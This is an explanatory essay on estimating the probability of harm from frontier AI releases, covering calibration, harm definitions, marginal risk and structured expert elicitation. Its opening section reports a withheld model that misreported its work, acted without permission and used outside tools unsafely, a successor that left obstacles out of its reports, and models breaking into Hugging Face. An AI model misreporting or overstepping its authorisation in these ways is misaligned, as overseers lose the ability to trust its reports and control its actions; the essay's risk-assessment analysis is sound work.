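# Calibrated Probability Estimates for Frontier AI Release and Deployment Decisions

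## Release decisions and the shortage of outcome data

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Before a company releases one, someone has to judge how likely the release is to lead to serious harm. Companies often express that judgement in words such as "low", whereas a probability estimate expresses it as a number. An estimator's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should occur. Calibration is hard to check for frontier AI because almost none of the severe harms in question have happened yet.

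On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its bounds and avoiding "laziness", where the model gives up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models on laziness.

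The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, gave more detail on the internal tests, and the blogger thezvi quotes its interview with Jain in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month earlier, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

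Jain described the bar as "extremely high" in a statement also quoted in AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Neither that statement nor the reports by CBS News, AFP and the Associated Press give a probability of harm, or even a test score that the model would have needed. AFP called the decision a cancellation, while the Associated Press reporter Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, supported the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but added that the published information did not establish how likely this model was to cause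 harm.

Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, in which OpenAI describes its tests of the model. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI therefore released a model that had regressed on one form of honest reporting, after holding back another that had regressed on both honest reporting and scope. There may be excellent reasons for the difference, but outsiders can't see what threshold separated the two decisions.

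### The choices and who makes them

Release options range from withholding a model to general release, where anyone who signs up or pays can use it. A staged release begins with a few users and widens. GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even then, OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, so a single launch can give some users abilities that others don't get.

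A developer can also limit a release to vetted users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company used the model internally, then gave access to a small set of outside customers, and did not offer it to the general public. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs, and that a version was released publicly several months later.

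A company may also use a model only internally. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called "Model 2", apparently stronger than anything it had on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and work in which the model acts on its own, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never means to release, so this may not be another case, like GPT-6.1 Astra, of a model too dangerous to ship. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi speculates that danger, or a wish not to speed up competitors, could also explain the decision.

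None of these options brings the risk to zero. Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview addresses an internal threat, in which a model with wide access to a company's systems tampers with code or distorts safety research. CBS News reported that the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still in testing. An estimate for a release decision therefore has to compare the risk of releasing with the risk of whatever the developer would do instead.

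Developers make most release decisions. At OpenAI, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The same month, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all users. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision in the Science Media Centre roundup but argued that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process alone. His objection also applies to probability estimates, because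 the company that estimates the risk usually also earns money from the release.

### Why past outcomes help so little

People estimating the risk of a model release have far less outcome data than car insurers do, partly because catastrophes are rare. Consider a hypothetical record of twenty comparable, independent releases, none of which led to a catastrophe. The probability of such a record is 98% if the risk per release is 1 in 1,000 (0.999^20 ≈ 0.98), and 82% if the risk is 1 in 100. The record is only 1.2 times as likely under the smaller risk, even though the two risks differ tenfold. It is strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 5, which would produce twenty releases without a catastrophe only about 1% of the time, but it does little to narrow the range of risks that developers and regulators argue about.

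Real releases are also not comparable in the way the sum requires. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it relied on its track record. It argued that its earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide dangerous goals across heavy use, so warning signs would have appeared. None had, so its way of building models probably doesn't produce such goals. But the jump in ability from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was larger than between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave the argument less weight. This seems right, and it means the track record is weakest as evidence when a new model is a big step up. Small steps are no guarantee either, since GPT-6.1 Astra got worse despite being a minor update by its version number.

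Safeguards (the filters, monitoring and access rules around a model) make outcome data even harder to interpret. According to TechCentral, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted. A year without harm from Fable 5 would therefore be weak evidence about Mythos 5. It also would not show why Fable 5 had caused no harm, since the filters might have stopped determined attackers or no determined attackers might have tried.

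When harm does occur, someone still has to connect it to a model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that much of the data lacks this link. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm it. Incident reports often lack detail on the tools involved, estimates of the damage vary widely between sources, and developers may publicise successes and leave out failures.

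Even perfect records would not show what would have happened without the release. The attacker might have used another model or managed without one. Jackson and colleagues expect this to become harder to determine because attackers are building AI into their operations in ways outsiders can't easily see, leaving fewer and fewer cases without AI to compare against. They think the only remedy may be experiments in which recruited participants attempt a task with and without a model. When a developer withholds a model, no one sees what its release would have caused. If OpenAI staff privately thought GPT-6.1 Astra had a 5% chance of causing serious harm after release, no one will ever find out whether they were right.

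Tests and expert opinion have to substitute for the missing outcome data, and both are unreliable. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, can indicate that a model has an ability but is a poor measure of how often people will use it to do damage. Some benchmarks no longer measure even ability well. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Experts can consider more than the tests cover, but Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without any data to calibrate on.

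### What the number means

With so few outcomes to count, a probability of harm from a release is a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency. It measures how strongly a person expects the harm, given what they know. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 2% would regard $2 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Two well-informed people can give different probabilities without either making a mistake in arithmetic.

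Some probability estimates are better than others. A person's estimates can contradict each other, as when they give harm within six months a higher chance than the same harm within a year. A person who makes many forecasts also builds up a record. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and it rains, that single forecast was neither right nor wrong, but after a hundred days we can judge the forecaster by comparing the forecasts with how often it rained.

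In a hypothetical town, it rains on 30 of 100 days. It rains on 24 of the 40 days that begin with a dark sky and on 6 of the 60 that begin with a clear one. Three hypothetical forecasters look at the same sky.

| Forecaster | Chance of rain given on the 40 dark days | Chance given on the 60 clear days | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 30% | Yes | No |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
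| Cora | 95% | 50% | No | Yes |

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Ada has it, since it rained on 30% of the days to which she gave 30%, but she is no use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. What she lacks is discrimination, the degree to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Cora separates wet days from dry ones exactly as well as Ben does, and her numbers are far too high. Someone who had kept her record could correct for this by reading her 95% as 60% and her 50% as 10%. Nobody could do the same for Ada. (Scoring formulas, which grade both qualities at once, belong with the checking of calibration.)

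An estimator who gave every new model the same low risk estimate would be in Ada's position. The estimate might be right on average, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which model to hold back. Cora's problem is nearly as bad for AI, because correcting it requires a record of outcomes.

Ada's 30% is the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a comparable set of past cases. Somebody has to choose that set, which is called the reference class. For a forecast about a day in July, one could count all past days, only July days, or only July days with a dark morning sky. A narrower class resembles the forecast day more closely but contains fewer days. This tradeoff is severe for model releases. "All public releases of AI chat models" is a big class, but most of its members were far weaker than today's systems. "Broad releases of models that OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity"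 describes GPT-6.2 Astra well, but that class had no members until September 3, 2026.

### Capability and risk

That first member was GPT-6 Astra. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's scheme for rating dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that here it means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model broadly, with stronger protections against harmful use.

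That was consistent, whether or not it was wise. Jackson and colleagues treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks in themselves. Harm also depends on whether people want to do damage, whether safeguards stop them, and how well targets are defended, so a high score on a hacking test informs only part of a risk estimate. The same model presents different risks behind strict access rules and on the open internet, even though its capabilities are the same. Anthropic relied on this distinction when it assessed Mythos Preview, leaving out the risk pathways that depend on external use because the public had no access.

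Nor does a danger have to show up as a new ability. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its conduct, what it did without permission and how truthfully it reported it. An estimate has to take in ability, conduct, safeguards and access together, and making one involves roughly these steps, with returns to earlier ones as evidence comes in:

1. Define the harm precisely, including its size, the time limit and the release option in question.
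2. Question experts in a structured way, and combine their answers where they disagree.
3. Break the path to harm into steps, estimate each, and put the pieces back together.
4. Revise the result in the light of tests and incidents.
5. Check the calibration of the people and methods behind it, as far as outcomes allow.
6. State the estimate with its uncertainty, and get people outside the team to review it.
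7. Compare it with a limit fixed beforehand, and choose among the release options.

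## Defining the event whose probability is wanted

Nobody can put a useful probability on "this model is safe to release", because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether it is true. A forecaster needs to know what harm counts, how large it must be, by what date it must occur, what part the model must have played, how the developer will release the model, and who will decide whether the event happened. If the question leaves one of these open, one expert may answer 3% and another 30% only because they pictured different events.

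Forecasters use the clairvoyant test to check whether a question is defined precisely enough. A question passes if someone who could see everything that will ever happen, but couldn't read the questioner's mind, could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will the model cause a serious cyberattack?" fails because "serious" and "cause" are vague and it gives no date. A question about large language models on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), has a title that continues "in some important way", so a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as important.

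A question can pass the test and still produce an answer that surprises people. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accurate forecasting records). In May and June 2026 it asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the order didn't count because both models had already been released, though many people would call it a government restricting an AI release.

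### How much harm, and by when

The California Legislature's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), offers a ready-made severity threshold. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. Shortening this to "more than 50 deaths" would leave out an incident that seriously injures 60 people and kills none. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the figure as 100 people, so the number is a political choice. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds as SB 53.

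Under SB 53, the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists these three acts as alternatives to the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. That reading would include a model escaping its developer's control without causing harm, which the statute excludes.

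Researchers use other thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. One tier in AIRO, the institute's dashboard of forecasts by language models, starts at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm. The thresholds work out to $2 billion per death in the first definition, $2.2 million in the second and $100,000 in the third, so the definitions weigh deaths against money very differently.

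| Source | People | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | 50 dead | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO tier | 100,000 dead | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| MIT | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

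The values in the last column vary by a factor of 20,000. In the expert panel's question, 50 deaths look far easier to reach than $100 billion, so the answer is probably in large part a forecast about deaths. That makes it unsuitable for estimating the risk of expensive cyberattacks.

The probability depends heavily on how much harm the event must cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that the 50-death or $100 billion event would happen by the end of 2050. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the institute reports 2% by the same year, from the same survey. Either number could truthfully be reported as expert opinion on the danger from AI. Metaculus forecasters gave 75% to *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, with the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion. The same wording drew 40% with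 the threshold at 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, but the two figures date from different months of 2025, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

Verbal ratings have the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates several risks "very low", but it defines a catastrophic risk as something like an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Readers can infer almost nothing about the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from a "very low" chance of global destabilisation.

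The time window matters as much. AIRO's language models put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.01% within 12 months and 6% by 2050. Spread evenly over 24 years, that 6% would be about 0.25% a year, or 25 times the 12-month estimate, so dividing a long-run risk by the number of years doesn't give the risk for the next year. SB 53's definition has no time window, which may suit a law, but a forecaster has to add one. A short window lets people check the forecast sooner but misses harm that takes longer to arrive, such as an attack planned in month 11 and carried out in month 14.

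An event defined by a damage threshold doesn't record how far the damage exceeds that threshold. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the think tank GovAI, estimates that the 2017 computer worm WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and that NotPetya, the same year, caused about $10 billion. NotPetya would count once under a $1 billion threshold, and so would an attack ten times worse. For this reason, *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as expected harm over a stated period, which is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Expected harm is better for weighing costs against benefits, but a yes-or-no event is easier to ask experts about and to check. A developer who wants both advantages can ask about several thresholds.

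### What the model must have done

"Materially contribute" is a looser test than some others. The RAISE Act, as it stood in October 2025, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. AIRO's catastrophe question requires AI to be the proximate cause. An attack in which human hackers used a model to write half their code could meet the "materially contribute" test but fail the other two.

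The harm also needs to be defined precisely enough for someone to trace the model's part in it. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. No one could detect a $1 billion rise in a total that uncertain, since it would be an increase of only 0.2%, so it is better to ask about the damage from a single incident.

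Developers' thresholds mostly don't define events of this kind. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI's two cybersecurity levels describe what a model can do, and Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold. Google DeepMind's policy does refer to added harm at "severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI, but a clairvoyant would still need to know how much harm counts as severe.

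### The example event

The following case is invented, as are all the numbers attached to it here and in later sections. A developer has finished a model with strong hacking abilities and must choose between general release and release to vetted users. The example event is:

> Within 12 months of general release, use of the model materially contributes to one cyber incident that costs more than $1 billion.

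That sentence doesn't yet pass the clairvoyant test. It needs some fine print:

- The cost is the victims' direct losses plus their spending on recovery, worldwide, up to 12 months after the attack. What other firms then spend on better defences doesn't count.
- One incident means one campaign by one attacker or group, however many organisations it hits.
- The model materially contributes if it did part of the attackers' work, or carried out the attack itself, and the attack would probably have failed or cost less than $1 billion without help from any AI. It makes no difference whether a rival's model could have given the same help.
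- General release means open sign-up, with the tools and safeguards the model has at launch. Use by people who get around the safeguards counts. If the developer withdraws the model early, the 12 months keep running.
- Three experts from outside the company decide, 18 months after the window closes, whether the event more likely than not happened. They can also rule that nobody can tell, which is different from "no".

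The definition mentions tools because Jackson and colleagues argue for assessing the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the bare model. The judges will need access to confidential records. For example, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, but exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. Even with the records, WannaCry would have been hard to judge, because damage estimated at "approximately $1 billion" could be above or below the threshold.

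The example event is wider than SB 53 because it includes attacks that people direct with the model's help, but narrower because it covers only cyber incidents and only their cost.

For the other release option, the event is:

> Within 12 months of release to vetted users only, use of the model materially contributes to one cyber incident that costs more than $1 billion.

Vetted users are organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The public gets no access during the 12 months. An attacker who steals a vetted user's login still counts, and the other detailed conditions still apply.

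Anterola and colleagues model the difference between release options with a single multiplier. Public access through the developer's servers has a multiplier of 1, restricted access has a lower one, and publishing the model's weights, which lets anyone run and alter a copy, can have a higher one. If vetting cut exposure to a fifth, a 2% chance of the example event would fall to roughly 0.4%, assuming that incidents remain rare and equally damaging. They offer the multipliers as illustrative guesses and call the evidence on release conditions the weakest part of their model. A single multiplier for all users may also be too simple, because vetting probably stops a teenage hacker more reliably than it stops a government agency with a convincing front company.

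### With the release and without it

Some of the attacks in the example event would have happened anyway, with another company's model. To find out what a release adds, one can ask for paired conditional forecasts. The same forecaster gives the probability of harm on the assumption that the developer releases the model, then on the assumption that it doesn't, and subtracts:

added risk = P(harm given release) − P(harm given no release)

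The Forecasting Research Institute has used such pairs, but its conditions concern AI's abilities rather than one company's decision. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes its survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test, the estimate rose fivefold to 1.5%.

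For a release decision, the harm forecast with and without the release can't be one that names the model. Suppose a forecaster gives the example event 2% under general release. Without a release, outsiders can hardly use the model, so the same event gets nearly 0% and the difference is still about two percentage points. The forecaster needs a harm that can happen either way, such as a $1 billion cyber incident to which *any* AI model materially contributes. If that gets 11% with the release and 10% without, the release adds one percentage point. The figure with the release would have been nearer 12% if none of the attacks in the 2% would have happened without it.

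Forecasters can also mistake the assumption of release for evidence about the model. A developer that releases a model has presumably seen reassuring test results, so a forecaster told to "assume the release goes ahead" may lower the risk estimate for reasons unrelated to the effect of releasing. One remedy is to ask the forecaster to imagine that the release was decided by a coin toss. "No release" also needs a definition, such as internal use only for the full 12 months.

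### Marginal and absolute risk

The one percentage point is a marginal risk, the risk this release adds given the other models available. The 11% is closer to an absolute risk, the whole risk from systems of this kind. Marginal risk bears on whether this developer's decision makes the world more dangerous, and absolute risk bears on whether the world is too dangerous with such systems in use at all. A release can add little risk even when the absolute risk is very high.

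Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also uses "absolute risk" for the risk that remains after the company's own safeguards.

Measuring marginal risk also requires choosing a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. They object to using a competitor's model because a company can't easily measure a rival model's abilities or see all its safeguards, and because some harms grow with the number of users even when the models are equally dangerous. Small increases can also accumulate unnoticed.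 If ten releases in a row each add half a percentage point to the risk that existed just before, the total rises by five points while every developer truthfully reports half a point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same objection and asks developers to state whether their baseline includes existing AI models. SB 53 partly excludes existing models from the baseline, because its exemption for information available elsewhere applies only if the other source isn't a foundation model, a class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models.

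Anthropic replies that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning holds in a hypothetical case where the risk is 2% with neither of two similar models on the market and 5% with either or both. Once one is released, withholding the other does not lower the risk. But together the two models add three percentage points of risk, and each developer can report a marginal risk of zero by taking the other's release for granted.

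So the reply is a fair defence of one company's choice, but it doesn't answer the objection about total risk. Anthropic's policy partly answers it. If the company judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors and an account of the benefits. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, find the collective problem real and welcome the reporting of both kinds of risk, but they note that the company still largely assesses itself.

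## Questioning experts in a structured way

Expert elicitation is a procedure for obtaining probabilities from people. It sets in advance who answers, what they read first, whether they talk to each other and what form their answers take. If the developer instead emailed five specialists to ask how likely the example event is, their answers would depend heavily on the wording of the email and on who could see the replies. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, date the first attempt to standardise expert elicitation to 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had questioned its experts and found big differences between them.

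### What goes wrong with a bare question

Anchoring is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen. If the email asking for estimates mentions that the company won't release a model with a risk above 1%, the replies will tend to cluster around 1%, even though the company's limit isn't evidence about the risk. Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. A specialist asked in the week after a huge ransomware attack will probably give a higher estimate than they would have in a quiet month before it. They may also underestimate the risk of a kind of attack that nobody has seen yet.

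Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Someone who gives 90% ranges for ten unknown quantities should expect about one true value to fall outside its range. Colson and Cooke calculate that a calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more by bad luck, a 1% chance of missing four or more and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more.

They then looked at 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, in which established experts answered 7 to 17 questions whose answers the analysts could check. Of the 320 experts, 233 failed a test that a calibrated expert should fail about 5% of the time. If all of them had been calibrated, about 16 would have failed. About a third scored so poorly that a calibrated expert would do as badly by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Experts could also fail by giving ranges that were too wide, too high or too low, so the test measures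 miscalibration in general, not only overconfidence.

Putting the experts in one room adds social pressure. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn of dominating personalities and of halo effects, where a good impression of a person makes their arguments seem stronger. A junior tester whose private estimate is 10% may say 3% after the head of security has said 1%.

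Experts' conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. The people who know an unreleased model best usually work for the company that wants to sell it, and a consultant who sells cyber defences may gain from a high risk estimate. An organiser can make everyone declare their interests, ask for written reasons and recruit outsiders, but no procedure removes an employee's stake in the answer.

### Asking for a range

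A common way to get a range from an expert is to ask four questions in a fixed order. Suppose the developer wants to know how many criminal groups will try to use the model for a major attack in its first 12 months.

1. What is the lowest plausible number? (The expert says 10.)
2. What is the highest plausible number? (60.)
3. What is your best estimate? (20.)
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest? (60%.)

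The best estimate comes third because an expert who starts with it tends to stay too close to it. The confidence question comes last so that the expert first picks a range that feels natural and then has to admit how often such ranges miss. Another expert may attach 80% to their range, so the analyst stretches all the ranges to one level of confidence, such as 90%:

new limit = best estimate + (old limit − best estimate) × 90 / stated confidence

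Here the range of 10 to 60 becomes 5 to 80. This stretching is crude because it assumes that uncertainty grows linearly, and it can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of groups, which the analyst has to set to zero.

Other protocols ask directly for percentiles. The expert thinks the 5th percentile has a 5% chance of being too high, the 50th (the median) is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the 95th has a 5% chance of being too low. People make mistakes with percentiles when the numbers are small. In an example from Hanea and Nane, an expert predicts how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased, and gives one as the median and zero as the 5th percentile. Taken literally, the zero implies a 5% chance that the number of diseased reefs will be negative, which is impossible.

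Ranges suit quantities that someone could eventually count. The example event will either happen or not, so its probability has no true value that a range could contain. An expert who answers "between 1% and 5%" is describing how far further evidence might move them, which is useful to know but can't be scored as right or wrong. For very small percentages, Hanea and Nane suggest getting experts to think in frequencies. An expert who is asked how many of 1,000 releases like this one would lead to the event has to choose between 2 and 20, while "very unlikely" could mean either.

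### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, questions experts separately. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual sequence. Each expert reads the same briefing and sends in an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the agreements, the disagreements and the reasoning behind the outlying answers. The experts revise, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

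Suppose the developer asks a panel of five experts to estimate the probability of the example event under general release. The experts, their estimates and their reasons are invented.

| Expert | First round | Second round | Reason given in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluator | 0.5% | 1% | Had forgotten that use by people who get around the safeguards counts |
| Security researcher | 1% | 1% | Very few past attacks have cost over $1 billion |
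| Insurance analyst | 2% | 2% | Saw no argument that was new |
| Incident responder | 5% | 4% | Accepted that some attackers would manage without AI |
| Policy researcher | 20% | 8% | Had added up separate attacks, though the definition requires a single one |

The median stays at 2%, while the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest shrinks from 40 to 8. The panel gained no new evidence about the model between the rounds. The two experts whose answers changed by the largest factor had misread the question, and anonymous feedback is good at exposing such mistakes. It is less good at preventing people from drifting towards the middle because they dislike standing out, and the final numbers can't be used to tell whether experts agreed for this reason or because they corrected a misreading.

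IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate, lets the experts talk to each other. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a first estimate, usually by answering questions like the four above. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses them with a facilitator, who asks for counterarguments and clears up differences over what the question means. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these with a formula. The experts don't have to agree, which takes some of the pressure out of the discussion.

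In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first make private judgements, then discuss them and agree on one distribution, which divides 100% of the probability among the possible values. To keep the loudest people from negotiating the result among themselves, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The group also agrees on an explanation for its result, which a board may prefer to an average of private opinions. But the method depends heavily on the facilitator, and Colson and Cooke note that methods built on group interaction can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics.

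The time expert panels take is a serious obstacle to using them for AI release decisions. Lorenz and Fritz report that a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. A US assessment of five nuclear power plants used several hundred experts over several years. OpenAI took less than two months to get from withholding GPT-6.1 Astra to releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so a Delphi study that began with the first decision would still have been running at the second. Lorenz and Fritz propose using language models as panel members, an idea that belongs in the discussion of simulated experts. A developer using human experts can recruit and train the panel and settle the questions while the model is still in training, so that only the estimates have to wait for test results. IDEA seems the best fit for that timetable,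 because its discussion can fit into an afternoon.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi, IDEA and SHELF don't require any check on whether the experts are good at expressing uncertainty. Roger Cooke's classical model is built around that check. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis to test against data. The experts answer the target questions, whose true answers nobody knows yet, along with seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.

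Good seed questions are hard to find. Colson and Cooke rule out general knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people do and their scores don't predict how they will do in their own field. Hanea and Nane prefer questions about the same subject whose answers will come out shortly after the session. For the example event, one could ask what percentage of ransomware victims in an insurer's next quarterly report will have paid, or what share of newly published software flaws attackers will exploit within a month.

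For each question the expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The calibration score starts from the distance between the expected shares and the observed ones:

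D = 2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that landed in a bin, p is the share that should have landed there, and the sum runs over the four bins. An empty bin adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a standard statistical curve (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. It measures how well the data fit the claim that the expert is calibrated, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the expert was right 80% of the time.

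The information score rewards narrow ranges:

information = average over the questions of Σ p ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of a background range that each bin covers. The background range normally extends a little beyond all the experts' answers and the true value, and for percentages it can be 0 to 100. An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and is zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. The cutoff is the value that gives the weighted combination of experts the best score on the seed questions.

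This example uses three invented experts and ten seed questions whose answers are percentages. The true answers are 12, 25, 35, 44, 48, 52, 57, 66, 74 and 91. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three percentiles for every question. The cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | Percentiles given | True answers per bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
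| Dana | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 77% |
| Emil | 30, 50, 70 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.056 | 23% |
| Farid | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0% |

For Dana, D = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2), which is about 0.89 and gives a score of 0.83. Hanea and Nane point out that this is the highest possible score with ten questions, because ten answers can't split into exact shares of 5% and 45%.

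Farid's ranges are five times as informative as Dana's, but his calibration score is over 400 times lower. According to Colson and Cooke, information scores within a study usually differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

Four of Emil's ten answers fell outside his 90% ranges, which would happen to a calibrated expert only about 1% of the time, yet his calibration score is well above the cutoff. The score also tests whether answers fall above and below his medians about as often as they should, which his did, so it has less power to detect ranges that are too narrow.

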